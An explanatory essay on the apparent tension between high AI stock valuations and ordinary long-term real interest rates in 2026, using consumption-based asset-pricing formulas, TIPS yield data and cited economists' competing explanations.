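# Why AI stocks are priced so high while long-term real interest rates look ordinary

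## What is the apparent conflict between AI stocks and government bonds?

Share prices and government bond yields both depend on what investors expect over the next few decades. In late 2026, investors are paying prices for AI-exposed stocks (the shares of chipmakers, large cloud companies and AI developers) that only very large future profits would justify. On 2 December, they were also lending to the US government for ten years at about 2.9% a year above inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In textbook theory, that yield would be above 10% if investors confidently expected AI to multiply the rate of economic growth.

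AI stocks therefore look like a bet on a technological revolution, while government bonds look like a bet on business as usual. Whether the two conflict depends on what each price measures and how big a revolution we mean. The strong version is transformative AI, which *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through people's consumption or a risk to human survival.

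### Share prices as present values

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, which reach shareholders as dividends and share buybacks. A dollar due in twenty years is worth less than a dollar today, partly because the buyer could invest today's dollar in the meantime and partly because the future dollar may never arrive. Investors therefore mark down each expected payment by a yearly discount rate, k, and add up the results to get a present value:

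P = D₁/(1 + k) + D₂/(1 + k)² + D₃/(1 + k)³ + …

Here P is the share price, D₁ is the payment expected in one year, D₂ is the payment expected in two, and so on. The discount rate, k, is the safe real rate (the return on a safe bond after inflation) plus a premium for risk. If the safe real rate is 2.5% and the risk premium is 4.5%, k is 7%, and $100 of profit expected in twenty years adds about $26 to today's price.

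A share price can rise because investors expect more profit or because they discount the same profit less heavily, and we can't tell which from the price alone. Andrews and Farboodi say this is why they study bonds. A safe bond's payments are fixed in advance, so its price can change only if investors discount those payments differently.

### Real yields and TIPS

A real yield is the annual return on a bond after inflation. It determines how much more someone can consume later by consuming less now. Someone who gives up one basket of groceries today can have about 2.1 baskets in thirty years at a real yield of 2.5%, or about 23 baskets at 11%.

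An ordinary Treasury bond pays fixed dollar amounts whose future purchasing power is unknown. Its yield combines a real return with compensation for expected inflation, and investors can only estimate the split. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) avoid this problem. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the government sells them for terms of 5, 10 or 30 years and pays interest every six months at a fixed rate, on a principal that rises and falls over the term. The principal follows consumer prices, so if an investor holds $1,000 of TIPS at a 2% rate and prices rise by 3%, the principal becomes $1,030 and a year's interest on it is $20.60. At maturity the investor gets back the adjusted principal or the original amount, whichever is larger. Because the payments keep their purchasing power, the market yield on TIPS is a real yield that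 anyone can look up.

Yields on long-term TIPS are an imperfect measure of real interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, list the main flaws: the yields include a term premium (extra yield for uncertainty about future rates), TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries, and their protection against deflation has some value of its own. They judge these distortions to be modest, which seems fair when the question is whether yields are closer to 3% or 11%.

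The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.07% in early December 2026, of which a little over two points was compensation for inflation. The increase during the year, however, came mostly from real yields. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) found this by comparing Treasuries with TIPS from late February to late September.

### How expected growth enters the interest rate

People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now. If everyone expects it, lenders become scarce and the real interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to save after all. Economists call the underlying motive consumption smoothing, and the simplest models turn it into a formula:

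r ≈ ρ + γμ − ½γ²σ²

The real interest rate is r. Impatience, ρ, is the rate at which people discount the future because it is later or because they may not live to see it. The mean growth of log consumption is μ, which is roughly the average growth rate of consumption, and the variance of log consumption growth is σ². Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. When γ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and when γ is 2, a quarter as much.

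To derive the formula, suppose a saver gives up one unit of consumption this year and receives eʳ units next year. The loss is the value of a unit today, which in these models is C₀ raised to the power −γ, where C₀ is today's consumption. The gain is eʳ units, each worth C₁ to the power −γ next year, discounted for impatience. If the expected gain exceeded the loss, people would save more and push the rate down, so the two are equal in equilibrium. When log consumption growth follows a normal distribution, the expected value of (C₁/C₀) to the power −γ is e to the power (−γμ + ½γ²σ²). Substituting this into the equality and taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula.

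The last term has a minus sign because uncertainty makes people save more, which lowers the rate. They save more because a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size helps.

Set impatience at 1% and σ at 2%, and compare ordinary growth of 1.5% a year with fast growth of 10%:

| Expected growth | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 10% a year | 11.0% | 20.9% |

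Uncertainty lowers these figures by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The effect would be larger if investors thought AI might bring either a boom or a slump. Raising σ from 2% to 20% lowers the bottom-right figure from about 21% to 13%. That is still several times any real yield available in 2026, but it shows that growth alone does not determine yields.

### The argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

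Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this logic to AI in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. They reworked it as an academic paper that November and revised the paper again in June 2026. They challenged a view common among AI researchers in San Francisco, that AI will soon bring either unheard-of prosperity or human extinction. They observed that expecting either outcome pushes real interest rates in the same direction.

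For the prosperity scenario, they used a benchmark of 30% annual economic growth, about ten times the usual pace. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, increasing growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%.

A risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because there is no reason to save for a year in which nobody will be alive. Each percentage point of yearly risk therefore adds almost one point to ρ. A risk of 3% a year, which compounds to about 26% over a decade, would add about three points to the real rate. Hopes of an AI boom and fears of extinction thus both raise the real rate, whereas they can move stock prices in opposite directions, since a boom might make stocks soar and extinction would make them worthless.

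Chow and colleagues then looked at actual yields. The 30-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero as late as March of that year. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. The researchers saw two possible explanations. Either bond investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years, or they were badly wrong and anyone who recognized this could profit by betting on higher rates.

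History supports the link between growth and real interest rates reasonably well. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede faster growth over the following ten to twenty years. But the observations overlap heavily and growth in the four countries moves together, so the charts contain fewer independent data points than they appear to. The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues adds forecasters' surveys from 89 countries, in which expected growth and real rates also rise together. None of these samples includes growth near 10% in a rich country, let alone 30%, so the argument extrapolates far beyond them.

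The evidence on extinction is much thinner. A search for studies of interest rates under existential risk found essentially none, so the available evidence is about individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their expected lives, and young people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but they cannot show how a whole bond market would behave.

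The test is also less sensitive than the worked examples suggest, because they treat fast growth as certain. Take a thirty-year bond, with γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, and suppose investors see a one-in-five chance of 10% growth throughout and otherwise expect 1.5%. The yield rises only from about 2.5% to 3.2%. At even odds it reaches about 4.6%, well below the midpoint between the two scenarios' yields. The bond's payment is worth most to its owner if growth is slow, so the price depends mostly on that case. Fast growth also raises the yield less if it starts later. If 10% growth is certain but starts only in year fifteen, average growth over the thirty years is 5.75% and the yield is about 6.75%. Ordinary yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect fast growth soon, but rather weak evidence against their seeing a less-than-even chance of it.

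In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in twenty or twenty-five years but within historical norms. Halperin argued that expected growth of 10% or 30% would stand out in yields, but 5% would be hard to detect. Halperin attributed much of the rise in yields since the pandemic to central banks' fight against inflation, and thought that heavy borrowing by technology companies to build data centers was probably adding to it. Even a rise caused by AI may therefore reflect current demand for loans more than expected future wealth.

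### Why AI share prices seem to point the other way

Investors who pay a high price for a chipmaker or an AI developer must expect large profits, unless they accept a low return or make a mistake. The obvious source of such profits is AI that does much of the economy's work. But such an economy ought to grow fast, and if investors expect fast growth, real yields ought to be high already.

High yields would also make the share prices harder to justify. In the present-value example, $100 of profit twenty years away was worth $26 at a discount rate of 7%. If the safe rate rose to 11%, as the formula implies for 10% growth, and the risk premium stayed at 4.5%, the discount rate would be 15.5%. The same $100 would then be worth less than $6, and expected profits would have to be about 4.6 times as large to support the old price. AI share prices are therefore high partly because yields are ordinary,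 even though the two seem to conflict.

According to an appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), if investors expected transformative AI, interest rates would be high, and prices would be high for the owners of advanced AI and businesses that complement it, but lower for companies that AI could replace. The markets of 2026 match half of this pattern, because AI owners are expensive but interest rates are not very high.

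Financial journalists often write about a different split between stocks and bonds, where the worry is that yields are too high to justify high stock prices. In May 2026, Axios' *The "bliss trade" behind the stock/bond split* reported that stocks were at record highs while the 30-year Treasury yield had passed 5%, and attributed the rise in yields to inflation, war and government debt. The AI puzzle is that yields seem too low given how highly AI stocks are priced.

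Much of the puzzle comes from confusing the claim that AI will make some firms rich with the claim that it will transform the economy. Andrews and Farboodi make the same distinction when they ask whether enthusiasm for AI reflects belief in its transformative potential or only in profit opportunities that may never lead to widespread prosperity. Suppose that in a hypothetical economy producing $30 trillion a year, AI firms come to earn an extra $1.5 trillion a year within a decade. At twenty times yearly profits, those extra earnings are worth $30 trillion, equal to a full year's output. If the money comes entirely out of other firms' profits and workers' wages, total output has not changed and the formula gives no reason for yields to move. If it is all new output, the economy ends the decade 5% larger than it otherwise would have been. That is about half a percentage point of extra growth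 a year, which with γ at 1 adds about half a point to the ten-year real yield.

Living standards could also rise sharply while AI shares disappoint investors, if AI developers compete so hard that their customers keep nearly all the gains.

### Candidate answers

Economists and investors have offered several ways to reconcile the two prices, and more than one may be right.

- A few firms may earn large profits from AI, at the expense of rivals and workers or through modest gains in output, without much faster growth overall.
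- Growth may speed up while safe yields stay modest, for instance because the people who set the price of safe bonds share little in the gains. Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe rate falls to near zero.
- The people who set the price of AI stocks may hold different beliefs about AI from the people who set the price of government bonds.
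- Stocks or bonds may be mispriced. Stock buyers may be too optimistic, or bond buyers may be overlooking transformative AI, as in the second reading that Chow and colleagues offered in 2023.

A share price can be higher than expected profits alone would justify without being a mistake. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households whose share of the economy's consumption would shrink if AI suddenly took off. These households may pay extra for AI stocks as insurance, because the stocks would pay off when that share shrank.

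## How high are AI valuations and real yields now?

### AI stocks

A few AI-exposed companies make up a very large part of the US stock market. On 6 October 2026, Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft accounted for more than 21% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. Technology firms made up 44.1% of a similar index, the FTSE USA, in August. Randall (2026) cited that figure from the index provider FTSE Russell in *AI capex and rising real yields reshape advisor asset allocation*, and noted that it was more than the weight of nine other industries combined. Both numbers are only rough guides to AI exposure, because Apple's profits depend on AI much less than Nvidia's do and the technology category includes software companies that AI might put out of business.

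The S&P 500 closed at about 7,290 on 4 December, 79% above its close on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. To judge whether that is expensive, investors use the price-to-earnings ratio, or multiple, which is the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. The forward version uses analysts' forecasts for the next twelve months. The cyclically adjusted version uses average earnings over the past ten years, corrected for inflation, so that one unusual year doesn't distort the ratio.

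These two ratios can differ widely in a boom. Suppose a company's shares cost $40 each. Over the past ten years it earned $1 a share in each of the first nine and $2 in the last, and analysts expect $2.50 next year. The forward ratio is 16, but the cyclically adjusted ratio is about 36. The shares look reasonably priced to an investor who trusts the forecast, but very expensive to one who expects profits to fall back.

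The US market in 2026 has some of the same features. Laidley (2026) reported in *Why Are Stocks and Bond Yields Rising at the Same Time?* that analysts expected third-quarter earnings for the S&P 500 to be 29.5% higher than a year earlier, after two quarters of growth above 25%. They expected technology profits to rise about 65%. Prices rose more slowly, with the index about 17% higher than a year before when it reached its record high on 6 October. Investors were therefore paying roughly 10% less for each dollar of quarterly profit than in October 2025.

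Higher multiples probably contributed to the rise in stock prices since ChatGPT's release. For the multiple to have stayed the same, earnings would have had to rise by 79%, as much as prices did. If earnings grew by 25% in 2026, they would have needed to grow by about 13% a year in the three years before that, but they barely grew in 2023. The early part of the rally therefore came in large part from investors paying more per dollar of profit, while the recent part came more from profit growth.

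But much of the profit comes from other AI-exposed companies. When a cloud company buys chips for a data center, the chipmaker records the revenue at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Their combined reported profits therefore rise before anyone has paid to use the data center. Randall reports that free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, has turned negative at four of the five largest US cloud companies, and that their spending on AI may exceed $1 trillion in 2027. High earnings are good evidence of an investment boom, but only indirect evidence that AI will make the economy much richer. Some of the earnings growth is also unrelated to AI, because high oil prices probably doubled the energy sector's third-quarter profits.

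AI stocks then fell sharply in the autumn. *Tug-of-War* (Yardeni 2026) reports that the S&P 500 dropped 11.6% between its October record and 20 November, and attributes November's losses to fears of a bust in AI investment. Over November as a whole, the index lost 3.1%, but its information technology sector lost 9.7% and the Philadelphia index of chip stocks lost 11.7%.

Stocks rose sharply on Monday 23 November on news that Jensen Huang was back as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia gained more than $1.1 trillion in market value that day, the largest one-day gain in stock market history, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026). By 4 December the S&P 500 was still about 7% below its record.

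That one-day gain is a reason to doubt that AI share prices forecast economic growth. Huang's return may well have changed how much of the AI market investors expected Nvidia to win, but it can hardly have changed how fast they expected the whole economy to grow.

### Real yields

The ten-year TIPS yield was 2.95% on 3 December, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). For earlier dates, the table uses monthly averages from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database and its archive, ALFRED. The ten-year figures for 2026 come from ALFRED, and the rest come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and its 30-year equivalent.

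| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007, before the financial crisis | 2.69% | No official figure |
| November 2021 | −1.06% | −0.44% |
| December 2022 | 1.36% | 1.40% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| August 2026 | 2.40% | About 3% |
| 3 December 2026 | 2.95% | Probably above 3% |

The August figure for the 30-year yield comes from a Reuters analysis by Robertson (2026), *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. The December entry is an inference. The 30-year real yield was higher than the ten-year yield in every month from 2010 to 2024, and the ten-year yield has risen about half a point since August. The December 2022 average is below the year-end figure of 1.6% because yields rose during the month.

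Robertson described the August level as near an 18-year high. The official 30-year series began only in February 2010, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026), so the comparison presumably relies on older bonds that still had many years to run in 2008. Auctions allow a cleaner comparison. The Treasury sold 30-year TIPS on 20 August at a real yield of 2.973%. *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) identified this as the highest for that term since October 2001, when a similar bond sold at 3.465%. Between those two auctions, there was a period of more than eight years when the Treasury sold no 30-year TIPS.

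Between November 2021 and December 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by four percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of that rise came before ChatGPT's release, while the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was raising interest rates to fight inflation. Most of the rise from the 2021 lows therefore had causes other than AI.

The increase in 2026 is a better candidate for an AI effect. In March, the Treasury auctioned ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 1.896% (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 1.896%*, 2026). By November the auction yield was 2.903%, the highest in 24 years, according to Tipswatch. A one-point rise causes large losses for people who already own bonds. In August, for example, the Treasury sold more of a 30-year TIPS that it had first sold in February at a yield of 2.473%. The yield was half a point higher in August, and the price was about 10% lower.

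In 2023, Chow and colleagues described a bet on higher real rates. The 30-year real yield has roughly doubled since then, so the bet would have made money, whether or not AI had anything to do with the rise.

### Is a 3% real yield unremarkable?

Today's yields are very high compared with the 2010s, when the ten-year real yield averaged about 0.4% and its highest monthly average was 1.51%, in March 2010. They also look high by the standards of the years before the financial crisis. From 2003 to 2007 the ten-year real yield averaged about 2.1% and never exceeded 2.69% in any month, which is still below today's yield.

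Real yields of 3% look normal only compared with those of the dot-com years. Enna (2025), in *Let's take the long view on real yields*, recalls that they were often well above 3% toward the end of that boom. Because the TIPS market is young, what counts as "normal" depends heavily on the years chosen. YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* gives a long-term average of 0.99%, which includes all the years of near-zero and negative yields.

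A high real yield also doesn't always mean that investors are optimistic. The highest monthly average in FRED's ten-year series, which starts in 2003, is 2.89%, from November 2008, when investors were in a financial crisis and not expecting a boom. Enna attributes the spike to panic selling of all kinds of assets. Because TIPS are relatively hard to trade, buyers in a panic may demand a much lower price for them, which raises the yield.

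However, a yield of 2.95% is plainly low compared with the 11% or more that the interest-rate formula gives if growth of 10% a year is certain. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, a yield of 2.95% implies expected growth of about 2% a year, which is close to the US economy's recent growth rate.

This calculation shouldn't be taken too literally. Applied to November 2021, it implies that investors expected consumption to shrink by 2% a year for a decade, which is absurd. The simplest formula leaves out central bank policy, demand for safe assets and other forces that can evidently move the yield by several percentage points.

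It is therefore more useful to ask how large a chance of explosive growth is consistent with the current yield. Suppose investors see some chance of 10% growth for the next ten years and otherwise expect 1.5%. Without that chance, the formula gives a yield of 2.5%. A chance of about 8% would raise the yield to 2.95%. If the yield would otherwise have been 2.1%, the average for 2003 to 2007, the chance would have to be about 15%.

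Both estimates assume that the possibility of explosive growth accounts for the entire gap between the normal yield and the actual one. The implied chance is smaller if government borrowing explains part of the gap, and larger if something else is holding yields down. Both estimates also assume that growth would take off immediately. Investors could think a boom beginning in 2032 considerably more likely without pushing the yield above 2.95%.

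### Competing accounts of the 2026 rise

Many investors blame borrowing by the companies building AI data centers. Robertson reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The five largest cloud companies accounted for 12.9% of investment-grade corporate bonds issued in dollars in the first part of 2026, up from 1.7% in 2024, according to FTSE Russell figures cited by Randall.

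Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute told Robertson that the AI build-out was adding to an unusual competition for capital. Charlie Ripley of Allianz similarly told Laidley that heavy issuance of long-term corporate debt was probably crowding out other borrowers to some extent. On this account, yields rise because companies want to spend a lot now, whether or not the spending eventually makes people richer.

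Other analysts give more weight to expected growth. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, argued in spring 2026 that AI was raising estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. He cited the Institute of International Finance, a banking trade group, which expects a successful AI boom to increase investment relative to saving. He also cited Barclays economists, who expect higher productivity and large investment needs to have the same effect. Jeffrey Buchbinder of LPL Financial told Laidley that most of the rise in interest rates came from stronger growth rather than fear of inflation.

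This account matters most for the puzzle, because it would mean that bond investors are already pricing in some of the gains from AI. But its supporters offer weak evidence. Mason Mendez of Wells Fargo reasoned that since real yields had risen faster than inflation expectations, the increase must reflect economic growth. That doesn't follow, because heavier borrowing and tighter monetary policy also raise real yields without raising expected inflation. In August, Ashok Bhatia of the investment firm Neuberger put US growth at only 1.5% to 2%, so if investors were reacting to growth, it was mostly growth they expected later.

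Dario Perkins, an economist at TS Lombard, doubts that an AI boom will keep yields high unless workers share in it. Dolan reports that Perkins found a close correlation between wages' share of national income and estimates of the natural rate. A plausible reason is that owners of capital save more of their income than workers do, so a shift from wages to profits increases saving. Perkins expects the wage share to recover, but it was still falling when Dolan wrote. If AI prolongs that decline, it could both raise profits and hold down yields, which would partly explain why AI stocks are priced so high while long-term real yields look ordinary.

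Governments are borrowing far more than AI companies. The US budget deficit was on course for about $1.9 trillion in 2026, or 6% of GDP, according to Robertson. Randall calls government borrowing the structural cause of higher real rates. Enna blames the inflation shock from the war in Iran and growing borrowing by governments and companies.

Real yields have also risen in Europe, where Al Cattermole of Mirabaud Asset Management considers spending on defense, energy and infrastructure more important than AI. This suggests that AI is not the only cause, but AI could still have a large effect, since investors move money between countries and heavy borrowing in the United States can raise yields elsewhere. The deficit explains the high level of yields better than their rise in 2026. Enna was already writing about uncertainty over future deficits in June 2025, when the ten-year real yield was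 about 2%.

The fourth explanation is monetary policy. High oil prices set back the Federal Reserve's progress against inflation. The Fed raised interest rates in September and signaled more increases. Max Kitson of Barclays, who also credits strong growth, adds that central banks have stopped the bond purchases that used to hold yields down.

Tom Lawler, a housing economist, compared three models that split the ten-year yield into the short-term rates investors expect and the term premium. According to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), expected short-term rates account for much of the year's increase in all three models, although their estimates of the term premium differ. The gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields barely changed between the end of 2025 and mid-October.

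Lawler's comparison counts somewhat against the idea that a flood of government and corporate bonds was the main reason yields rose, because the effect of those bonds would probably appear mostly in the term premium. The comparison can't separate monetary policy from expected growth, because the ten-year average of expected short-term rates reflects both. Investors may expect higher short-term rates because the Fed is fighting inflation, because they think AI has raised the natural rate and the Fed will have to follow, or because they expect the data-center boom to keep demand for loans high.

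The accounts also overlap because cloud companies borrow to build data centers partly out of optimism about AI's profits. Growth may eventually follow if they are right, but their borrowing will have raised yields even if they are wrong, and yields could then fall again once the companies stop building. Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights told clients to expect real yields to keep rising until they stop the borrowing that has been driving them up.

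### Stocks and yields rose together

For much of 2026, AI stocks and real yields moved in the same direction. On 5 October the nominal ten-year Treasury yield closed above 5.3%, a 24-year high, and the next day the S&P 500 set its record. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, during the AI sell-off. The bond market has now moved too, so any remaining conflict between it and AI stock prices is that yields have moved too little.

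How far the rise in real yields falls short depends on the kind of AI boom one has in mind. If the whole one-point rise since March reflected expected growth, then with γ at 1 investors would have raised their forecast of annual growth over the next ten years by about one percentage point. The economy would end the decade roughly 10% larger than they had expected. With γ at 2, the same rise would imply half as much extra growth.

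Either would be a major technological success by historical standards and would be enough to support very large AI profits. The extra $1.5 trillion a year in the earlier example required only about half a percentage point of extra growth, even if all of it was new output. Growth of 10% a year would require yields to rise by more than eight percentage points.

Higher real yields make future profits worth less today. In the earlier example, a one-point rise in the safe real rate reduces the value of the $100 profit from about $26 to $21. Share prices could therefore reach records despite higher yields only if investors expected larger profits or accepted a smaller reward for risk. Analysts did become more optimistic, and Christian Galipeau of the Franklin Templeton Institute told Laidley that forecasts of full-year S&P 500 earnings had risen every week of the year.

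## What does a stock price measure that a bond yield does not?

A company's future profit depends on how large the economy becomes and on how much of it the company's owners receive. The yield on a safe bond depends only on the economy's growth, because the bond's payments are fixed. In the simplest models, a stock price mostly reflects the owners' share. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also makes investors richer, so each dollar of those profits is worth less to them.

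### From profits to prices

The derivation applies the saver's calculation behind the interest-rate formula to a small stake in a company, which costs P today and pays Dₜ in year t. As before, an extra unit of consumption is worth C₀ to the power −γ today and Cₜ to the power −γ in year t. Investors mark down each year's payment for impatience by βᵗ, where β is e to the power −ρ (about 0.99 if ρ is 1%). Setting the cost equal to the expected gain gives the price:

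P = Σ βᵗ E[(Cₜ/C₀)^(−γ) Dₜ]

Here Σ means a sum over all future years and E means the expected value. The next step is to write the company's payout as a share of everything the economy consumes, Dₜ = sₜCₜ. Menzly, Santos and Veronesi (2004), in *Understanding Predictability*, used this device to price many companies in one model. They treated wages and government transfers as a further share, so that dividends did not have to add up to all of consumption. Substituting for Dₜ and dividing both sides by C₀ gives the stock's value relative to consumption today:

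P/C₀ = Σ βᵗ E[(Cₜ/C₀)^(1−γ) sₜ]

A safe bond that pays one unit in year n has a simpler price:

B = βⁿ E[(Cₙ/C₀)^(−γ)]

The company's share, sₜ, does not appear in the bond's price at all. Growth appears in both prices, but with different exponents. When γ is 1, the exponent in the stock's formula is zero and growth drops out:

P/C₀ = Σ βᵗ E[sₜ]

To see why, suppose AI firms will receive 5% of all consumption in 2050. If the economy turns out four times as large as people had expected, the firms' payout is four times as large too. But with γ at 1, people who are four times as rich value an extra dollar a quarter as much. The payout is therefore worth the same today as if the economy had grown as expected.

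In the earlier example, when the safe rate rose to 11%, a profit due in twenty years had to be about 4.6 times as large to support the same share price. If the economy grew 10% a year, it would be about five times as large by then as it would be with 1.5% growth, so a firm whose profit grew as fast as the economy would earn roughly enough to support that price.

Only expected growth drops out. Growth that has already happened raises C₀, and stock prices rise in proportion. But *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2019) attributes only 25% of the increase in the real value of US corporate equity per person between 1989 and 2017 to economic growth. It attributes 40% to a shift of income toward shareholders, mostly at workers' expense, and the rest to lower interest rates and a lower price of risk. Changes in shareholders' share of income can evidently move the stock market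 a great deal. However, these shareholders were already receiving the extra income, while buyers of AI stocks are paying for a larger share that they may never receive.

The share sₜ also counts only what reaches the stock's owners. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a 2023 appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish to their original post, lists several ways AI could transform the economy without enriching those owners. A government might nationalize the leading developer, a developer might have promised to give away profits above some limit, or the winner might be a private company whose shares are in no stock index. Any of these would reduce sₜ for listed AI companies without changing the expected growth that matters for bonds.

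### Why faster growth can lower the value of the stock market

For values of γ other than 1, expected growth does affect the stock's value, and the direction depends on γ. The simplest case is the whole stock market, with a constant share of consumption and a certain growth rate, g. Each year's term in the sum is then smaller than the previous year's by a rate of ρ + (γ − 1)g. Adding up the terms gives a ratio of price to yearly payout of about

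1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)g)

The table compares growth of 1.5% and 3% a year, with impatience at 1%.

| γ | Safe real rate at 1.5% growth | Safe real rate at 3% growth | Price/payout at 1.5% growth | Price/payout at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2% | 3.4% | 143 | 250 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 7.0% | 40 | 25 |

If γ is below 1, interest rates rise by less than growth does, so the larger payouts outweigh the higher discount rate and stocks become more valuable. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel. If γ is above 1, interest rates rise by more than growth does, so the market is worth less even though every company in it will earn more. The ratios in the first two rows are far too high for a real stock market because the example leaves out risk. Adding a risk premium to the denominator would lower all the ratios without changing the pattern.

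*Stock gyrations* (Cochrane 2018) uses the same reasoning to explain how stocks could fall on good economic news, as they did in February 2018. New York-listed stocks then cost about 40 times their yearly dividends, so the required return exceeded expected dividend growth by about 2.5 percentage points. Because that gap was so small, a half-point rise in real interest rates alone would lower prices by about 17%. Cochrane considered γ more likely to be above 1, in which case stronger growth would lower stock prices on balance.

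Economists often state the same condition in terms of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift spending between dates when interest rates change. In these models it equals 1/γ, so growth lowers the value of the stock market when the elasticity is below one. Chow and colleagues reverse the condition in their 2023 appendix and again in their academic paper from that November, writing that growth lowers stock prices when the elasticity is above one. This looks like a slip. In the paper, they go on to cite an elasticity of 0.1, which Best and colleagues estimated from the behavior of mortgage borrowers, and correctly conclude that stock prices would then fall strongly on news of faster growth. An elasticity of 0.1 means that γ is 10, so each extra point of growth would raise the safe rate by ten points.

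Economists disagree about the value of γ. Cochrane puts it between about ½ and 2. Chow and colleagues compared changes in real rates with changes in their survey forecasts of growth and got estimates from 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.53. If that average were right, growth of 10% would imply a safe real rate of only about 6%, and faster growth would raise stock prices. But Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact figure. Errors in measuring growth expectations would tend to bias it downward, and expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

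Stock prices offer a more direct test. *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2025) uses professional forecasts and option prices to split changes in long-term real rates into three parts: expected growth, uncertainty, and a remainder called pure discounting, which works like a change in impatience. In US data, stocks fell sharply when pure discounting increased, but their returns had only a small and statistically insignificant relation to the growth part.

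That is roughly what the formula predicts when γ is 1. Gormsen and Lazarus allow dividends to rise faster than consumption in good times, which makes the break-even value of γ higher than 1. Their result is therefore better evidence that the two effects of growth roughly cancel than it is for any particular value of γ. It also comes from decades in which long-term growth forecasts for rich countries changed by a percentage point or two, so it can't show what would happen if investors began to expect 10% growth.

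If government and corporate borrowing caused the rise in real yields in 2026, it probably acted like an increase in pure discounting, and stocks should have fallen. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that a one-percentage-point increase of that kind lowers US share prices by about 20%. If expected growth caused the rise, stocks need not have fallen. The stock market hit a record high in early October, when yields were also very high, which fits the growth explanation somewhat better. This isn't strong evidence, because analysts were raising their profit forecasts at the same time.

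### An example with both a larger share and faster growth

Suppose AI firms pay their shareholders 1% of the economy's consumption. Impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and ordinary growth is 1.5% a year. Investors then learn of a 20% chance that, after year 10, the AI firms' share will jump to 5% and stay there.

From year 11 onward, the expected share is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%, which is 80% more than before. Payouts after year 10 account for about 90% of the stock's original value (β to the power 10 is 0.905). The stock therefore gains 0.905 × 80%, or about 72%.

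Now suppose that growth would also jump to 10% a year in the AI scenario. The news then multiplies the firms' expected profit in year 30 by 6.3, compared with 1.8 without faster growth. The stock still gains exactly 72%, because nearly all the additional profit arrives when investors are so rich that they care little about it.

Unlike stock prices, bond yields depend entirely on whether growth changes. The table shows how both respond as the AI scenario becomes more likely.

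| Chance of the AI scenario | Gain in AI stocks, with or without faster growth | 30-year real yield without faster growth | 30-year real yield with 10% growth after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 36% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 72% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 181% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 362% | 2.5% | 8.2% |

If AI stocks rose by 72% while the 30-year yield stayed at 2.5%, an investor could conclude that the market expected AI firms to take a larger share of an economy growing at its usual pace. If the yield also rose to 3.1%, the investor could infer some chance of much faster growth. The next section discusses whether competition would let AI firms keep a larger share.

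The stock price measures only the expected share, which combines how likely the AI scenario is with how much the firms would gain from it. A high valuation can therefore reflect a small chance of enormous success or great confidence in modest success. For example, a 72% gain fits a 20% chance of a 5% share, an 8% chance of an 11% share, or certainty of a 1.8% share equally well.

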